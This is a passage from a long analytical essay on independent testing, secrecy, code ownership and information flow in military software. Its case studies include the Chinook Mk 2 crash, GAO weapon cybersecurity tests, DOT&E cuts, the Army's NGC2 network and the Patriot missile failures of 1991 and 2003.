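A rewrite could have solved this problem. According to the first memo, the mathematical method could reveal nothing that someone could not, in principle, have seen by reading the code and its documents. Rewriting a learned component would not make it readable in the same way. An honest tester might have to report every target-recognition module as "impossible to verify independently", and a buyer used to ignoring that finding would miss the cases where it mattered most. The buyer would need some other basis for its decision, such as strict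 limits on what the module can trigger.

### The crash on the Mull of Kintyre

In the weeks before the crash, the Mk 2 had several incidents related to its engine control system. Boscombe Down suspended its trials on 1 June 1994, according to TechTarget's *RAF Justice*, a dossier compiled by Computer Weekly. The next day the test centre sent a message stating "in strong terms that the HC2 [Mk 2] should not be flown". A later High Court judgment records the message, according to West Coast Today's *‘Meet us and listen’*.

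That day, a Chinook Mk 2, serial number ZD576, was carrying 25 passengers from Northern Ireland to a security conference in Inverness. They included almost all of Britain's senior intelligence experts on Northern Ireland. The helicopter hit a hillside in fog on the Mull of Kintyre in western Scotland, killing all the passengers and the four crew.

Nobody has shown that the software caused the crash. The helicopter carried no flight recorder, so investigators could not reconstruct what the engines did in the final minutes. Computer Weekly's dossier notes that the wreckage held the same fault code, E5, as the Chinook damaged in 1989. But in 1989 the code indicated only a problem with one sensor reading, and the engine did not run away until testers disconnected the other signal. The code is therefore a reason to investigate the engine control system, but it does not prove that the system failed.

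The investigators were poorly placed to follow this up. According to the dossier, nobody told them about the EDS analysis, and they asked the system's suppliers to help determine whether the equipment had been faulty. A tester's report that officials rejected before an accident can still be useful afterwards, but only if the investigators receive it.

Two senior RAF officers who reviewed the investigation found the pilots, Jonathan Tapper and Rick Cook, guilty of gross negligence. A House of Lords committee chaired by the Scottish judge Lord Jauncey concluded that the evidence did not justify blaming them. The government overturned the finding in 2011 after a review led by another Scottish judge, Lord Philip. The review found too little evidence to support a verdict of gross negligence, according to West Coast Today's *Former Defence Secretary*. Clearing the pilots did not establish that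 the helicopter was at fault.

The dispute is now about what the ministry told these inquiries. Liam Fox, who commissioned the Philip review as defence secretary, wrote to the prime minister in June 2026 that the ministry may have misled the review about the Mk 2's airworthiness. Lord Jauncey's son believes his father's committee would have worked completely differently if it had had the Boscombe Down evidence that emerged later, according to West Coast Today's *Son of Chinook crash inquiry judge calls for fresh review*. The committee did know something about the test centre's doubts. In October 2001 it asked a former Chinook test pilot, Squadron Leader Robert Burke, why Boscombe Down's pilots had refused to fly a Mk 2, according to the part of the hearing reproduced in Computer Weekly's *Chinook ZD576*.

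The victims' families applied for judicial review in September 2025 to challenge the government's refusal to order a new inquiry. On 14 July 2026 the High Court refused permission because they had applied too late, without ruling on the merits of their evidence. West Coast Today's *Chinook families vow to fight on* reported their solicitor as saying they would go to the European Court of Human Rights. By then the ministry had recalled about 280 archived files to look into the aircraft's airworthiness. In late October the Chinook Justice Campaign's *Andy Burnham supported us before becoming PM* (2026) said the families were still waiting for answers to 335 questions they had asked almost a year earlier.

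The campaign says that Boscombe Down's staff called the aircraft "positively dangerous", but in the memo that Computer Weekly published, those words describe one anomaly in the software. On the other side, The Register's *Please shut up about the Mull of Kintyre Chinook crash* (2010) called the RAF's Chinook fleet "a rare MoD success story". A good record in service counts against the idea that the software was bound to bring helicopters down. But it doesn't show that the ministry had good grounds for its decision in 1994, when that record did not exist and the ministry's own experts said they could not verify the code.

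### Breaking into American weapons

The testers in GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) had an easier case to make, because they could demonstrate the danger by attacking the weapons, mostly with simple tools. GAO reviewed reports on selected American weapons tested for cybersecurity between 2012 and 2017.

A two-person team got into a weapon system in an hour and had full control of it in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several weapons used commercial or open-source software with the default passwords still in place, so the testers looked up the passwords on the internet. One team made a message appear on operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Scanning alone caused parts of some systems to shut down, and one team had to stop its test for safety reasons after a scan.

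Operators often failed to notice the testers' attacks. One test team worked inside a system for several weeks without detection. When another team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because the system often crashed for no apparent reason. On a different system, the intrusion alarm was always red, so people had stopped paying attention to it.

Many programme officials nevertheless told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a cybersecurity assessment. Officials at one agency could not point to any test results and instead listed the security controls they had installed. Others dismissed their results as unrealistic because the testers had more information and access than an enemy would. The test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that real attackers have advantages too. An enemy can work on a weapon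 for months or years, while most test teams get a few days or weeks, and one had only 41 hours. Giving testers inside information partly makes up for this, and some attacks, such as trying a default password, don't require any.

Some programmes also failed to act on results they accepted. One test team found that only 1 of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment had been corrected, and used the remaining ones to take control of the system. Programme officials said that they had identified a solution but that contractor error had kept it from being put in place. The programme office had apparently not checked whether the contractor had done the work. It found out because testers came back, which suggests that testing should routinely include a second visit.

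These results cannot give a failure rate, because GAO picked its nine programme offices deliberately, its examples came from individual weapons, and programmes may have fixed some flaws before the weapons reached troops. Some systems did better, including one that kept out remote attackers but not insiders. The tests also mostly predate the effects of at least 15 policies and guidance documents that the Pentagon had issued or updated since 2014. The more lasting lesson is that showing programme officials that a weapon could be taken over in a day did not always persuade them.

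### An office that can report but not refuse

The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, is supposed to make such findings hard to ignore. Congress created the office in 1983, after a 91–5 Senate vote. A letter from members of both armed services committees, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), traces the decision to scandals over the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed tests.

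The services' own test agencies run most operational tests. DOT&E reviews their plans for major weapons, watches the tests and draws its own conclusions. Its director reports to the defense secretary and to Congress, so a general who dislikes a finding cannot keep it from either. By law, a major programme generally has to wait for DOT&E's report before full-rate production, but the department can then go ahead whatever the report concludes.

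The office therefore depends on persuasion, with mixed results. It has asked in several annual reports for the F-35 to log its in-flight restarts automatically, and the aircraft still does not. Publishing its reports helps, because members of Congress can quote them at hearings, but by the end of July 2026 the office's unclassified annual reports were no longer on its website.

### The cuts of 2025

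On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop any work that the law did not require and to cut its staff. Several sets of figures have circulated since then, and they measure different things:

| Published figures | What they count |
|---|---|
| 126 to 30 | Authorised civilian posts in May and June 2025, whether or not anyone filled them |
| 106 | Civilian posts actually filled before the cut |
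| 94 to about 46 | Staff according to early press reports, including military personnel |
| 45 | Authorised civilian posts in January 2026, after a partial recovery |
| 265 to 173 | Weapon programmes on the office's oversight list in fiscal 2024 and 2025 |
| 15 of about 110 | Programmes on the Pentagon's rapid acquisition route that were on the list in February 2026 |

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the figures of 126, 30 and 45, which leave out military staff. The figure of about 46 adds 15 military personnel and one senior executive to the 30 civilians, so comparing it with the 45 could wrongly suggest that nothing changed between June and January. The starting figures of 94 and 106 are inconsistent, because the smaller one is supposed to include more kinds of staff. On any of these counts, the office lost at least half its people or posts.

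Published figures for the size of the oversight list also conflict. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, the list held 173 programmes in May 2025 and then lost 90. In GAO's table, 173 is the number left after the removals, and the list had between 237 and 266 programmes in the previous four years. Staff cuts do not explain the whole drop. Some programmes left because they had finished testing, or because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them. The office decided that others no longer needed its oversight.

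Even with a shorter list and some posts restored, the office has nearly four programmes for each authorised civilian post, up from about two. The cuts were also uneven. The unit that assesses cyber defences went from 10 posts to 5 and back to 9, while the land warfare unit went from 19 to 4 and had recovered only to 5 by January 2026. The land warfare unit would be the natural one to test the armoured vehicle's camera-guided gun. Military Times (2026) reports that the reorganisation also abolished a directorate whose work included emerging technologies.

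The action officers, who assess individual weapons, told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes in fields they did not know, or both. They identified electronic warfare as one gap. Hegseth's order also ended the office's support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that manages the Pentagon's raw test data. For about two months action officers could not use this central store of data, while they were taking over work from departed colleagues. They also lost some of the secure rooms they needed for classified programmes.

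The office also lost seniority when more junior officials took over the duties of its deputy directors, who had been senior executives roughly equal to two-star generals. The office cannot give orders, so it relies on the services listening to it. GAO found that the deputies' seniority had influenced how relevant the services considered the office to their decisions about testing.

### Coverage of the rapid route

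The office's coverage is lowest for weapons programmes on the rapid route, or middle tier of acquisition, which its legal mandate does not explicitly include. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programmes, but in February 2026 the office covered only about one in seven.

The other six programmes, which are missing from the list, may still undergo testing by their own services, but they lack an outside judgement from an office with no stake in the schedule. Action officers worried that the services could choose the rapid route partly to avoid the operational and live-fire testing that other major programmes must do. GAO reported this concern but did not identify a programme that had done so.

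### The Pentagon's reasons, and how far the evidence goes

Hegseth argued in his memo that the office had "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of good equipment to troops. MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office* quotes his estimate that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. In a speech that November, he said the Pentagon meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", which meant accepting a greater chance of buying something flawed so that fewer troops had to go without equipment.

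The services already have their own test agencies, so a central office that reviews their plans duplicates some of their work. But removing that duplication is safe only if the remaining testers are just as free to report bad news, and a service's test agency belongs to the service that wants the weapon. Troops also bear the risk of any flaw that nobody finds, so some of the added acquisition risk will become operational risk.

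The Pentagon could strengthen its case by publishing the analysis behind the cuts. Congress told the office to explain how the reorganisation had affected its testing, but the office missed the deadline and had still not reported by May 2026. In August, the members of Congress who signed the letter to Hegseth were still asking what studies supported his decision and his estimate of savings.

GAO found that the cuts raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". It did not find a weapon that had reached troops with a problem the office would previously have caught. Much of its evidence came from action officers, who have an interest in a larger office, but the two-month loss of data and the count of rapid programmes don't depend on their opinion. The lack of a confirmed failure after one year is weak reassurance, because a flaw can take much longer to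 appear. If the office reports fewer problems from now on, outsiders will not know whether that is because weapons have improved or because fewer people are checking them.

The Pentagon can speed up testing without cutting testers. In a separate review in December 2025, GAO recommended that the Pentagon and the services involve testers when they first plan a purchase, test in repeated short rounds, and keep collecting users' opinions. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the letter from the members of Congress, it had carried out none of them by August 2026.

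Congress has already required the defense secretary to request enough money for the office to fulfil its legal duties. GAO's 2026 report made no formal recommendations but raised further options, such as writing the rapid route explicitly into the office's mandate and giving the Pentagon its own store of test data. Lawmakers could also consider whether the director has enough authority over staffing and senior posts. These changes would make it harder for a programme manager to field a weapon without an outside assessment, though the office still could not block one.

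## Secrecy and ownership of the code

Even an independent tester cannot find a fault in a product he is not allowed to examine, and both secrecy and ownership can keep him out. Governments classify information that an enemy could use, so the engineer who wrote a weapon's code may lack the clearance to learn how it failed in combat. Suppliers own their code and can decide what even the buyer may open, so a general with every clearance may have no right to read the code in a weapon his own service bought.

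### Finding a fault, sharing it and learning from it

Suppose the module on the armoured vehicle's gun mistakes one type of ambulance for a troop carrier. Secrecy reduces the number of people who might notice the error, because only people with a clearance may test the module against realistic targets, and a medic who knows that ambulance well may not have one. Ownership limits what the testers can examine. They can test the module on a picture of the ambulance if they think to, but they need the supplier's permission to check whether the training pictures included any.

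Once someone has found an error, other users of the code need to hear about it. If the army classifies the error, officials cannot warn an ally who has bought the same module but is not cleared to know about it. Even within one country, a programme office may have to show that it needs the information before it can receive it. A contract can also forbid the buyer from sharing the supplier's test results with another firm, and the supplier may not want to tell its other customers.

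Later designers can learn from an error only if they can read about it. The close calls that Sagan found in the nuclear archives had been classified for so long that many of the people who could have used the lessons had probably retired. A company's records can also disappear if it drops a product or goes out of business.

Civil aviation shares safety information much more openly than defence does. Under international rules, the country where an airliner crashes normally leads an investigation meant to prevent accidents rather than assign blame, and it should publish the final report, within a year if possible. When a regulator finds an unsafe condition, it issues a public directive that the airlines it oversees must obey. Engineers at rival manufacturers can read both the reports and the directives.

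Openness has limits even in civil aviation. Nine days after the Lion Air crash in 2018, the FAA published an emergency directive telling 737 MAX crews how to respond if the aircraft repeatedly pushed its nose down, but did not name MCAS, the software responsible. A second MAX crashed four months later. Armies must also always expect enemies to study an accident report for a way to bring down the next aircraft, while airlines have few such enemies.

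### What the buyer may open

American contracts settle the question of ownership through data rights, which are permissions to use, change and pass on software and technical information. They depend mostly on who paid for the development. The Pentagon's standard clauses have traditionally worked roughly like this:

| Who paid for the software | Usual rights | What the buyer may do with the code it holds |
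|---|---|---|
| The government | Unlimited | Inspect it, alter it and give it to any firm for any purpose |
| Both sides | Government purpose, usually becoming unlimited after five years | Inspect it, alter it and give it to other firms for government work only |
| The supplier, for a military product | Restricted | Use and alter it within limits, and let another firm in for narrow purposes such as correcting faults |
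| The supplier, for a commercial product | The supplier's ordinary licence | Whatever the licence allows, which often excludes seeing the source code |

These rights cover only what the supplier has handed over. If the contract did not require the supplier to deliver the source code, an army with unlimited rights may hold only the finished program, which a person can hardly read. The army may then have to buy the source code from the only firm that can sell it.

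Some purchases do not use the standard clauses. Under an Other Transaction agreement, a flexible contract that Congress allows for prototypes, the two sides negotiate data rights from scratch. The buyer can get better terms with a skilled negotiator, but may get worse ones if it is in a hurry.

Lawyers wrote the standard clauses with drawings and source code in mind. For a learned component, the buyer should also ask about three other things:

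- **Model weights** are the numbers that training produces, and they determine how the module behaves. An army with its own copy, and permission to use it freely, can run as many tests as it likes and hire another firm to retrain the module for a new theatre. If the module stays on the supplier's servers, the supplier can limit the tests or replace the model after them.
- **Training data** can reveal what the module never saw. An inspector could search the pictures for ambulances and find none. He could also check that the supplier had not tested the module on the pictures it was trained on.
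- **Test results** generally come with unlimited rights if the contract specifically ordered the tests. Results from tests that the supplier ran on its own account may stay with the supplier, including those on versions it abandoned.

If the army owned the weights, it would not need the supplier's permission to look for other vehicles that the module misreads. It still would not know why the module misreads the ambulance, because nobody can work out the reason from the weights.

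Suppliers have good reasons to refuse some of these requests. A rival that obtained the weights would have the product without paying for the training. An enemy that obtained them could try millions of disguises against the module on its own computers until one worked, so every extra copy is a security risk. As a compromise, inspectors could examine the module on the supplier's premises, or a neutral company could hold the code and release it if the supplier goes out of business. The buyer has the most power to insist on such terms before it chooses a supplier.

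### The Army's new command network

The US Army had trouble inspecting its own software for Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a network intended to give commanders and troops a shared picture of the battlefield. In July 2025 it awarded a team led by Anduril $99.6 million over 11 months to build a prototype for the 4th Infantry Division, according to the US Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025). The team included Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms. The Army used an Other Transaction agreement, and its announcement did not describe the data rights it had obtained.

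Anduril boasted that it had a prototype working in a battlefield test eight weeks after winning the contract. On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote that "we cannot verify that the software itself is secure". Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, reported the specific faults in Chiulli's memo:

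- Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or need.
- The system did not log what users did, so nobody could trace misuse.
- It hosted applications from outside firms that the Army had not assessed for security.
- One application had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment.

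Chiulli concluded that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk", because an enemy could gain lasting access without anyone noticing. The memo also described a "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight", according to Pomerleau, in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said that no vulnerabilities had been found in its own platform. Palantir's statement could be true without contradicting Chiulli, whose complaints covered the assembled system and the outside applications. The assembled system could still let a user see everything even if each firm's part passed inspection.

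Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, told Stone in early October that many of the problems had taken only days or weeks to fix. He thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. The Army also said an exercise on 15 September, ten days after the memo, went ahead without delay, according to dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2*.

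The published parts of the memo contain no accusation that a supplier refused to hand over code. Reviewers evidently examined some of the code, since they counted its vulnerabilities. The Army could not see what users were doing because the system kept no logs, and better data rights alone would not have created those logs. Ownership may have made inspection harder, but the known faults were mostly missing controls and reviews.

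### Did the checks work?

Garciga argues that the Army found the problems early, while the system was still a prototype, and told the suppliers to fix them. Finding such faults in one division's prototype is a clear improvement on what happened with WIN-T Increment 2, an earlier Army mobile network made by General Dynamics. When the insurance-industry magazine Carrier Management (2016) reported major cybersecurity vulnerabilities in that network, the Army had already sent it to 11 of its 32 combat brigades, and the Pentagon had approved full production.

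Critics can answer that these faults were fairly obvious. Administrators of ordinary office networks limit which files each employee can open and record who opens them. If the suppliers could fix many of the problems within days, they could probably have fixed them before Chiulli looked. Anduril called the repairs part of a normal process, but Chiulli had complained that there was no proper process for adding new software.

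Each reading is right about different people. Chiulli's office did its job, and the official responsible for authorising the system knew about the risk, as adequate practice requires. But the suppliers and the programme office had let the prototype reach that stage without basic protections. It was reasonable to expect the firms to avoid the known faults, since none of them depended on AI or on unforeseeable interactions.

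The evidence that the faults were repaired is weaker than the evidence that they existed. It comes mainly from the Army and Anduril, neither of which has published an independent retest. "Mitigated" can also mean that someone has disconnected a faulty application or restricted its use without fixing its code.

The public learned about this only because Breaking Defense obtained an internal memo. Palantir's shares closed 7.5 per cent lower on the day of Stone's report. The memo may or may not have contributed to that fall, but a supplier has a reason to want such memos kept private, because its investors may react to them.

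### NGC2 in 2026

The Army has since described a stricter process. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* reports that the platform now holds more than 40 applications from over 60 suppliers. Joe Welch, who oversees the Army's command-and-control purchases, says every application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before entering the operational environment. Army Cyber Command has also assessed the system's defences during testing. In a recent test, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it.

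These measures address Chiulli's complaints, but Army leaders also told Axios that cybersecurity had shaped the platform from the beginning, which seems inconsistent with the memo. Users have influenced the security controls too. Soldiers had to type long passwords repeatedly while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles, so commanders pushed the suppliers to let them log in once. Without that change, soldiers might have shared accounts or left their tablets unlocked.

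About 10,000 soldiers tried NGC2 in the Mojave Desert in July. Hardware overheated and some users lost their connection, but the Army declared the system ready to expand. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, called it "functional but not optimized" (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*, 2026). In September Anduril won a follow-on contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years, with work starting at I Corps, which is responsible for the Pacific (Lawrence, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*, 2026). In October nine companies won contracts worth $93.6 million to build more applications (Ceder, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*, 2026). Each new application will test whether the stricter reviews hold up under pressure to add software quickly.

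GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes an Army test report on an exercise early that year. The testers found progress in every layer of the system, but they postponed reviewing its vulnerabilities and its ability to survive new threats until future events. GAO also found that the Army had no detailed schedule for equipping its units and no estimate of the system's lifetime cost, although it tentatively planned to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032.

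Ownership of the code will matter more as NGC2 spreads. The layer that carries data between its applications runs on Lattice, which Military Times' *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system* (2026) describes as Anduril's proprietary system. Anduril says no single company should control every element of the network, and a common data layer does make applications easier to replace. But the data layer itself would be much harder to replace once every application depends on it. Other firms can connect to Lattice through its interfaces, but that does not give them the right to inspect how it handles their data. The Army will need that right in its own contract if it wants to check or repair Lattice without Anduril's help.

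### The reports that left public view

The public also lost access to much of the information available on faults in American weapons on 30 July 2026, when Amy Henninger, the director of the Pentagon's test office, restricted access to 25 years of the office's unclassified annual reports. Readers now need a Common Access Card, which the government issues only after an FBI background check, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon explained that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles".

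This makes some sense. One report might mention that a radio loses its signal in certain conditions, and another that a vehicle depends on that radio. An analyst could always have connected the two, but AI lets an enemy make such connections quickly across thousands of pages.

The argument is stronger for future reports than for old ones, which a foreign intelligence service has had up to 25 years to download. The office also removed the links but left the files on the same website, so anyone with the old addresses could still open them on 17 August, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026). POGO, a watchdog group, has published its own copies.

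POGO also thinks the removal broke the law. One statute requires the office to produce an unclassified annual report that needs no restrictions on its distribution, and another requires the Pentagon to put such reports online. Officials had briefly taken the reports down once before, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but they still gave printed copies to news organisations.

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation for the removal. Critics told Military Times that it was part of a wider effort to reduce oversight, since it followed deep cuts to the office's staff. The timing makes that suspicion reasonable but does not prove it, because officials could sincerely fear AI and also welcome less scrutiny.

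Earlier in the summer the Pentagon had blocked publication of GAO's annual F-35 report for a different reason, the first time it had done so in more than 20 years of reviews. According to the South China Morning Post's *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time* (2026), officials decided that the report contained Controlled Unclassified Information, which is not secret but which the government restricts. GAO could publish only the title, though the four defence committees in Congress still received the report.

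The restriction also affected other countries that are buying or flying the aircraft. A British defence minister told Parliament in September that his department had not seen the report (Allison, 2026, *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report*). Canada's defence department refused to say whether it had received a copy (Pugliese, 2026, *Reports outline litany of F-35 problems, but is RCAF paying attention?*). Britain is a partner in the F-35 programme and has other ways to learn about the aircraft's faults, so this does not necessarily mean that its pilots are flying without essential warnings. But its officials can no longer go online and read, for free, an assessment by auditors who neither build nor buy the aircraft.

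### What secrecy protects, and what cleared testers can do

Some faults do need to stay secret. If the gun's module fails to detect vehicles covered with a particular netting, an enemy who learns this can hide a column from it. Programmers can sometimes correct an ordinary bug in days, but the supplier may need months to fix this one, because it has to collect new pictures, retrain the module and test it again. Publishing the weakness before then could get soldiers killed.

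That is a reason to control the timing and detail of disclosure, not to withhold everything for good. Civilian security researchers commonly report a flaw privately to the company and publish it after a deadline, often 90 days. GAO's 2018 review of weapon cybersecurity described how testers broke into weapons but did not name them. An army could likewise warn its allies about the ambulance error, which endangers civilians, without publishing the netting problem, which mainly helps an enemy.

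Classified programmes can also be tested independently, because testers with the right clearances can work inside them and see details that no public report could contain. Evidence on how well these testers do is limited, since most of their findings are classified too, but the public cases suggest that they are good at finding faults. Test teams took over American weapons in the attacks GAO described, and Chiulli's office identified NGC2's problems from inside the Army.

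There is less evidence that the right people hear about these findings and act on them. In one GAO case, a programme had corrected only 1 of 20 known vulnerabilities. The same review found that the Pentagon struggled to share information and lessons about vulnerabilities. In the case of WIN-T, a representative cited security concerns and declined to discuss "specific improvements to operational units", so the public could not tell from him whether the brigades that already had the network were any safer. Publication helps because it lets people outside the programme ask why a fault remains a year later.

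Nobody outside government can compare classified programmes with open ones, because both the faults testers caught and those they missed stay secret. To judge how well security-cleared testers do, outsiders would need to know how many serious faults the testers found before troops received the equipment, how many appeared only afterwards, and how long the repairs took. The Pentagon could publish those figures without naming weapons or describing faults.

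## What buyers, contractors and operators know about the software they use

Knowledge about a fault can get lost even when no law or contract stops people from sharing it. Suppose an engineer who trained the module on the armoured vehicle's gun knows that almost all the training pictures came from dry countries. The integrator has to realise that this matters for a vehicle going to the Baltic, and the programme office has to order trials in snow. The gunner then has to be told when to distrust the box on his screen, in words he will remember when he is tired. At each handover, somebody has to put the fact in a form the next person can use, which takes expertise on both sides.

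In the 1991 Gulf War, a battery of the US Army's Patriot air defence system failed to fire at an incoming missile, and in the 2003 Iraq War, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft. None of these failures involved machine learning. In each case, people outside the crews had much of the information the crews needed.

### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 people and wounded 97, and no other attack of the first Gulf War killed more Americans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The Patriot battery guarding the nearby air base never fired. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a rounding error in the battery's computer.

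When a Patriot radar detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be a moment later and searches only that part of the sky, called the range gate. If the object is inside the gate, the computer confirms that it is a Scud and tracks it. The prediction depends on the object's speed and the time of the last detection, so an error in the time puts the gate in the wrong place.

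The battery's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the software converted the count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals. The Patriot's computer, a 1970s design, had room for only 24 binary digits and cut off the rest. If it kept 23 digits after the point, it stored one tenth as 838,860 ÷ 8,388,608, which is too small by about 0.0000000954. That assumption reproduces GAO's figures for the clock error. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3,600,000 tenths of a second, so the total error was

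3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds

GAO gives a Scud's speed as about 3,750 miles an hour, or 1,676 metres a second, so a timing error of about a third of a second would shift the gate by about 575 metres. GAO's table lists 687 metres, which implies a speed of about 2,000 metres a second, and the report does not explain the difference. The discrepancy does not affect the conclusion, because the shift grew in proportion to running time and the battery had run for about five times as long as it could before losing track of a Scud.

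| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres, from GAO) | Shift as a share of the gate | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% | Negligible |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% | Scud no longer in the centre |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% | System stops tracking the Scud |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% | Scud outside the gate |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% | The battery at Dhahran |

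Tracking depends on the time between two detections, so if the clock error makes both times wrong by nearly the same amount, the errors should cancel and do no harm. The computer scientist Robert Skeel explained in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992) that programmers had earlier added a more accurate way of converting the time but had not inserted it everywhere it was needed. The software then compared a time from one method with a time from the other, so the errors no longer cancelled and became dangerous.

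### A warning without a number

The Patriot's designers expected it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. They also expected each battery to operate for only a few hours in one place, to avoid detection. In the Gulf, the Army put batteries in fixed positions, left them running for days and used them against missiles that flew more than twice as fast as those aircraft. The Army was using the same clock under conditions its designers had not planned for.

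The first evidence of the problem came from users. Israeli commanders attached data recorders to their Patriots, which American commanders had declined to do for fear of causing an unexpected shutdown. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, received Israeli data showing a shift of 20 per cent after eight hours. Officials there knew that the system stopped tracking a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent. At 2.5 per cent an hour, that would happen after 20 hours.

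GAO found that the officials never used the data to work out this limit. They believed the Israelis' experience was unusual and that other users were not running their systems for eight hours or more at a time. They confirmed the loss of accuracy, corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was coming. They did not specify how long was too long, because they presumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target.

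The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived. Its crew could have reset the clock by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds. A message telling crews to restart every eight hours would have given them a workaround until the new software arrived. The software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Army blamed the delay on the time needed to arrange wartime transport.

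The project office did fairly well on the fifth requirement of adequate practice, since it took a report from the field and produced a correction in five days. It failed the fourth because its warning gave crews no limit they could act on. A restart would have given the battery a chance to stop the Scud, but no guarantee. Later in 1992, GAO found strong evidence that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead in only about 9 per cent of the war's engagements.

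GAO's report does not mention Raytheon, the Patriot's prime contractor, so it does not show whether the company's engineers had warned the Army about running the system for long periods. Any competent programmer could have understood the error. The project office lacked somebody who would ask how crews in Saudi Arabia were actually using the system.

### Two aircraft in 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base, killing both men on board. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of its inquiry, describes how the Patriot classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The system sent an electronic challenge, to which friendly aircraft reply automatically,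 and got no answer. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

Several things had gone wrong. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed without its crew knowing. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers had no direct link to a headquarters with a fuller picture of the air traffic. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, so they were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The soldiers had completed their training, but it had concentrated on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. This accident is closer to Perrow's idea of a normal accident than the Nimrod fire or the MAX crashes are, although people could have corrected most of these faults beforehand.

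On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had reported a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that after the loss of the Tornado the Army had told crews to keep their launchers on standby. When the false track appeared, an officer ordered the battery to make its launchers ready but did not order it to fire. The battery was still in automatic mode, so the computer fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The Army's precaution depended on everyone remembering that only the standby setting kept the computer from firing.

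A task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts who advise the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's record in *Patriot System Performance* (2005). The Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the task force judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably so. But coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 sorties in the same skies, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. The task force found that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. Engineers had designed the system for heavy missile attacks, and this way of operating suited those attacks but was a poor fit for conditions in Iraq.

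Two aircraft lost in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about one in 20,000. By the arithmetic for trials without failures, testers would have needed about 60,000 independent sorties without a mistake to show that the true rate was lower than that. The task force thought that Patriots might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would make the rate per radar contact far lower. A classifier that is almost always right can still cause deaths if it assesses enough aircraft, and in this case three airmen were killed in two weeks.

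### Why crews believe the screen

Automation bias takes two forms. People overlook a problem because the machine has not flagged it, or they follow a wrong recommendation when other evidence contradicts it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students watched gauges in a simple simulated flight, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed roughly two in five of the events it failed to point out, while students without it missed hardly any. Students with the aid also followed its wrong instructions more often than not, although the gauges contradicted it and the students knew the gauges were reliable.

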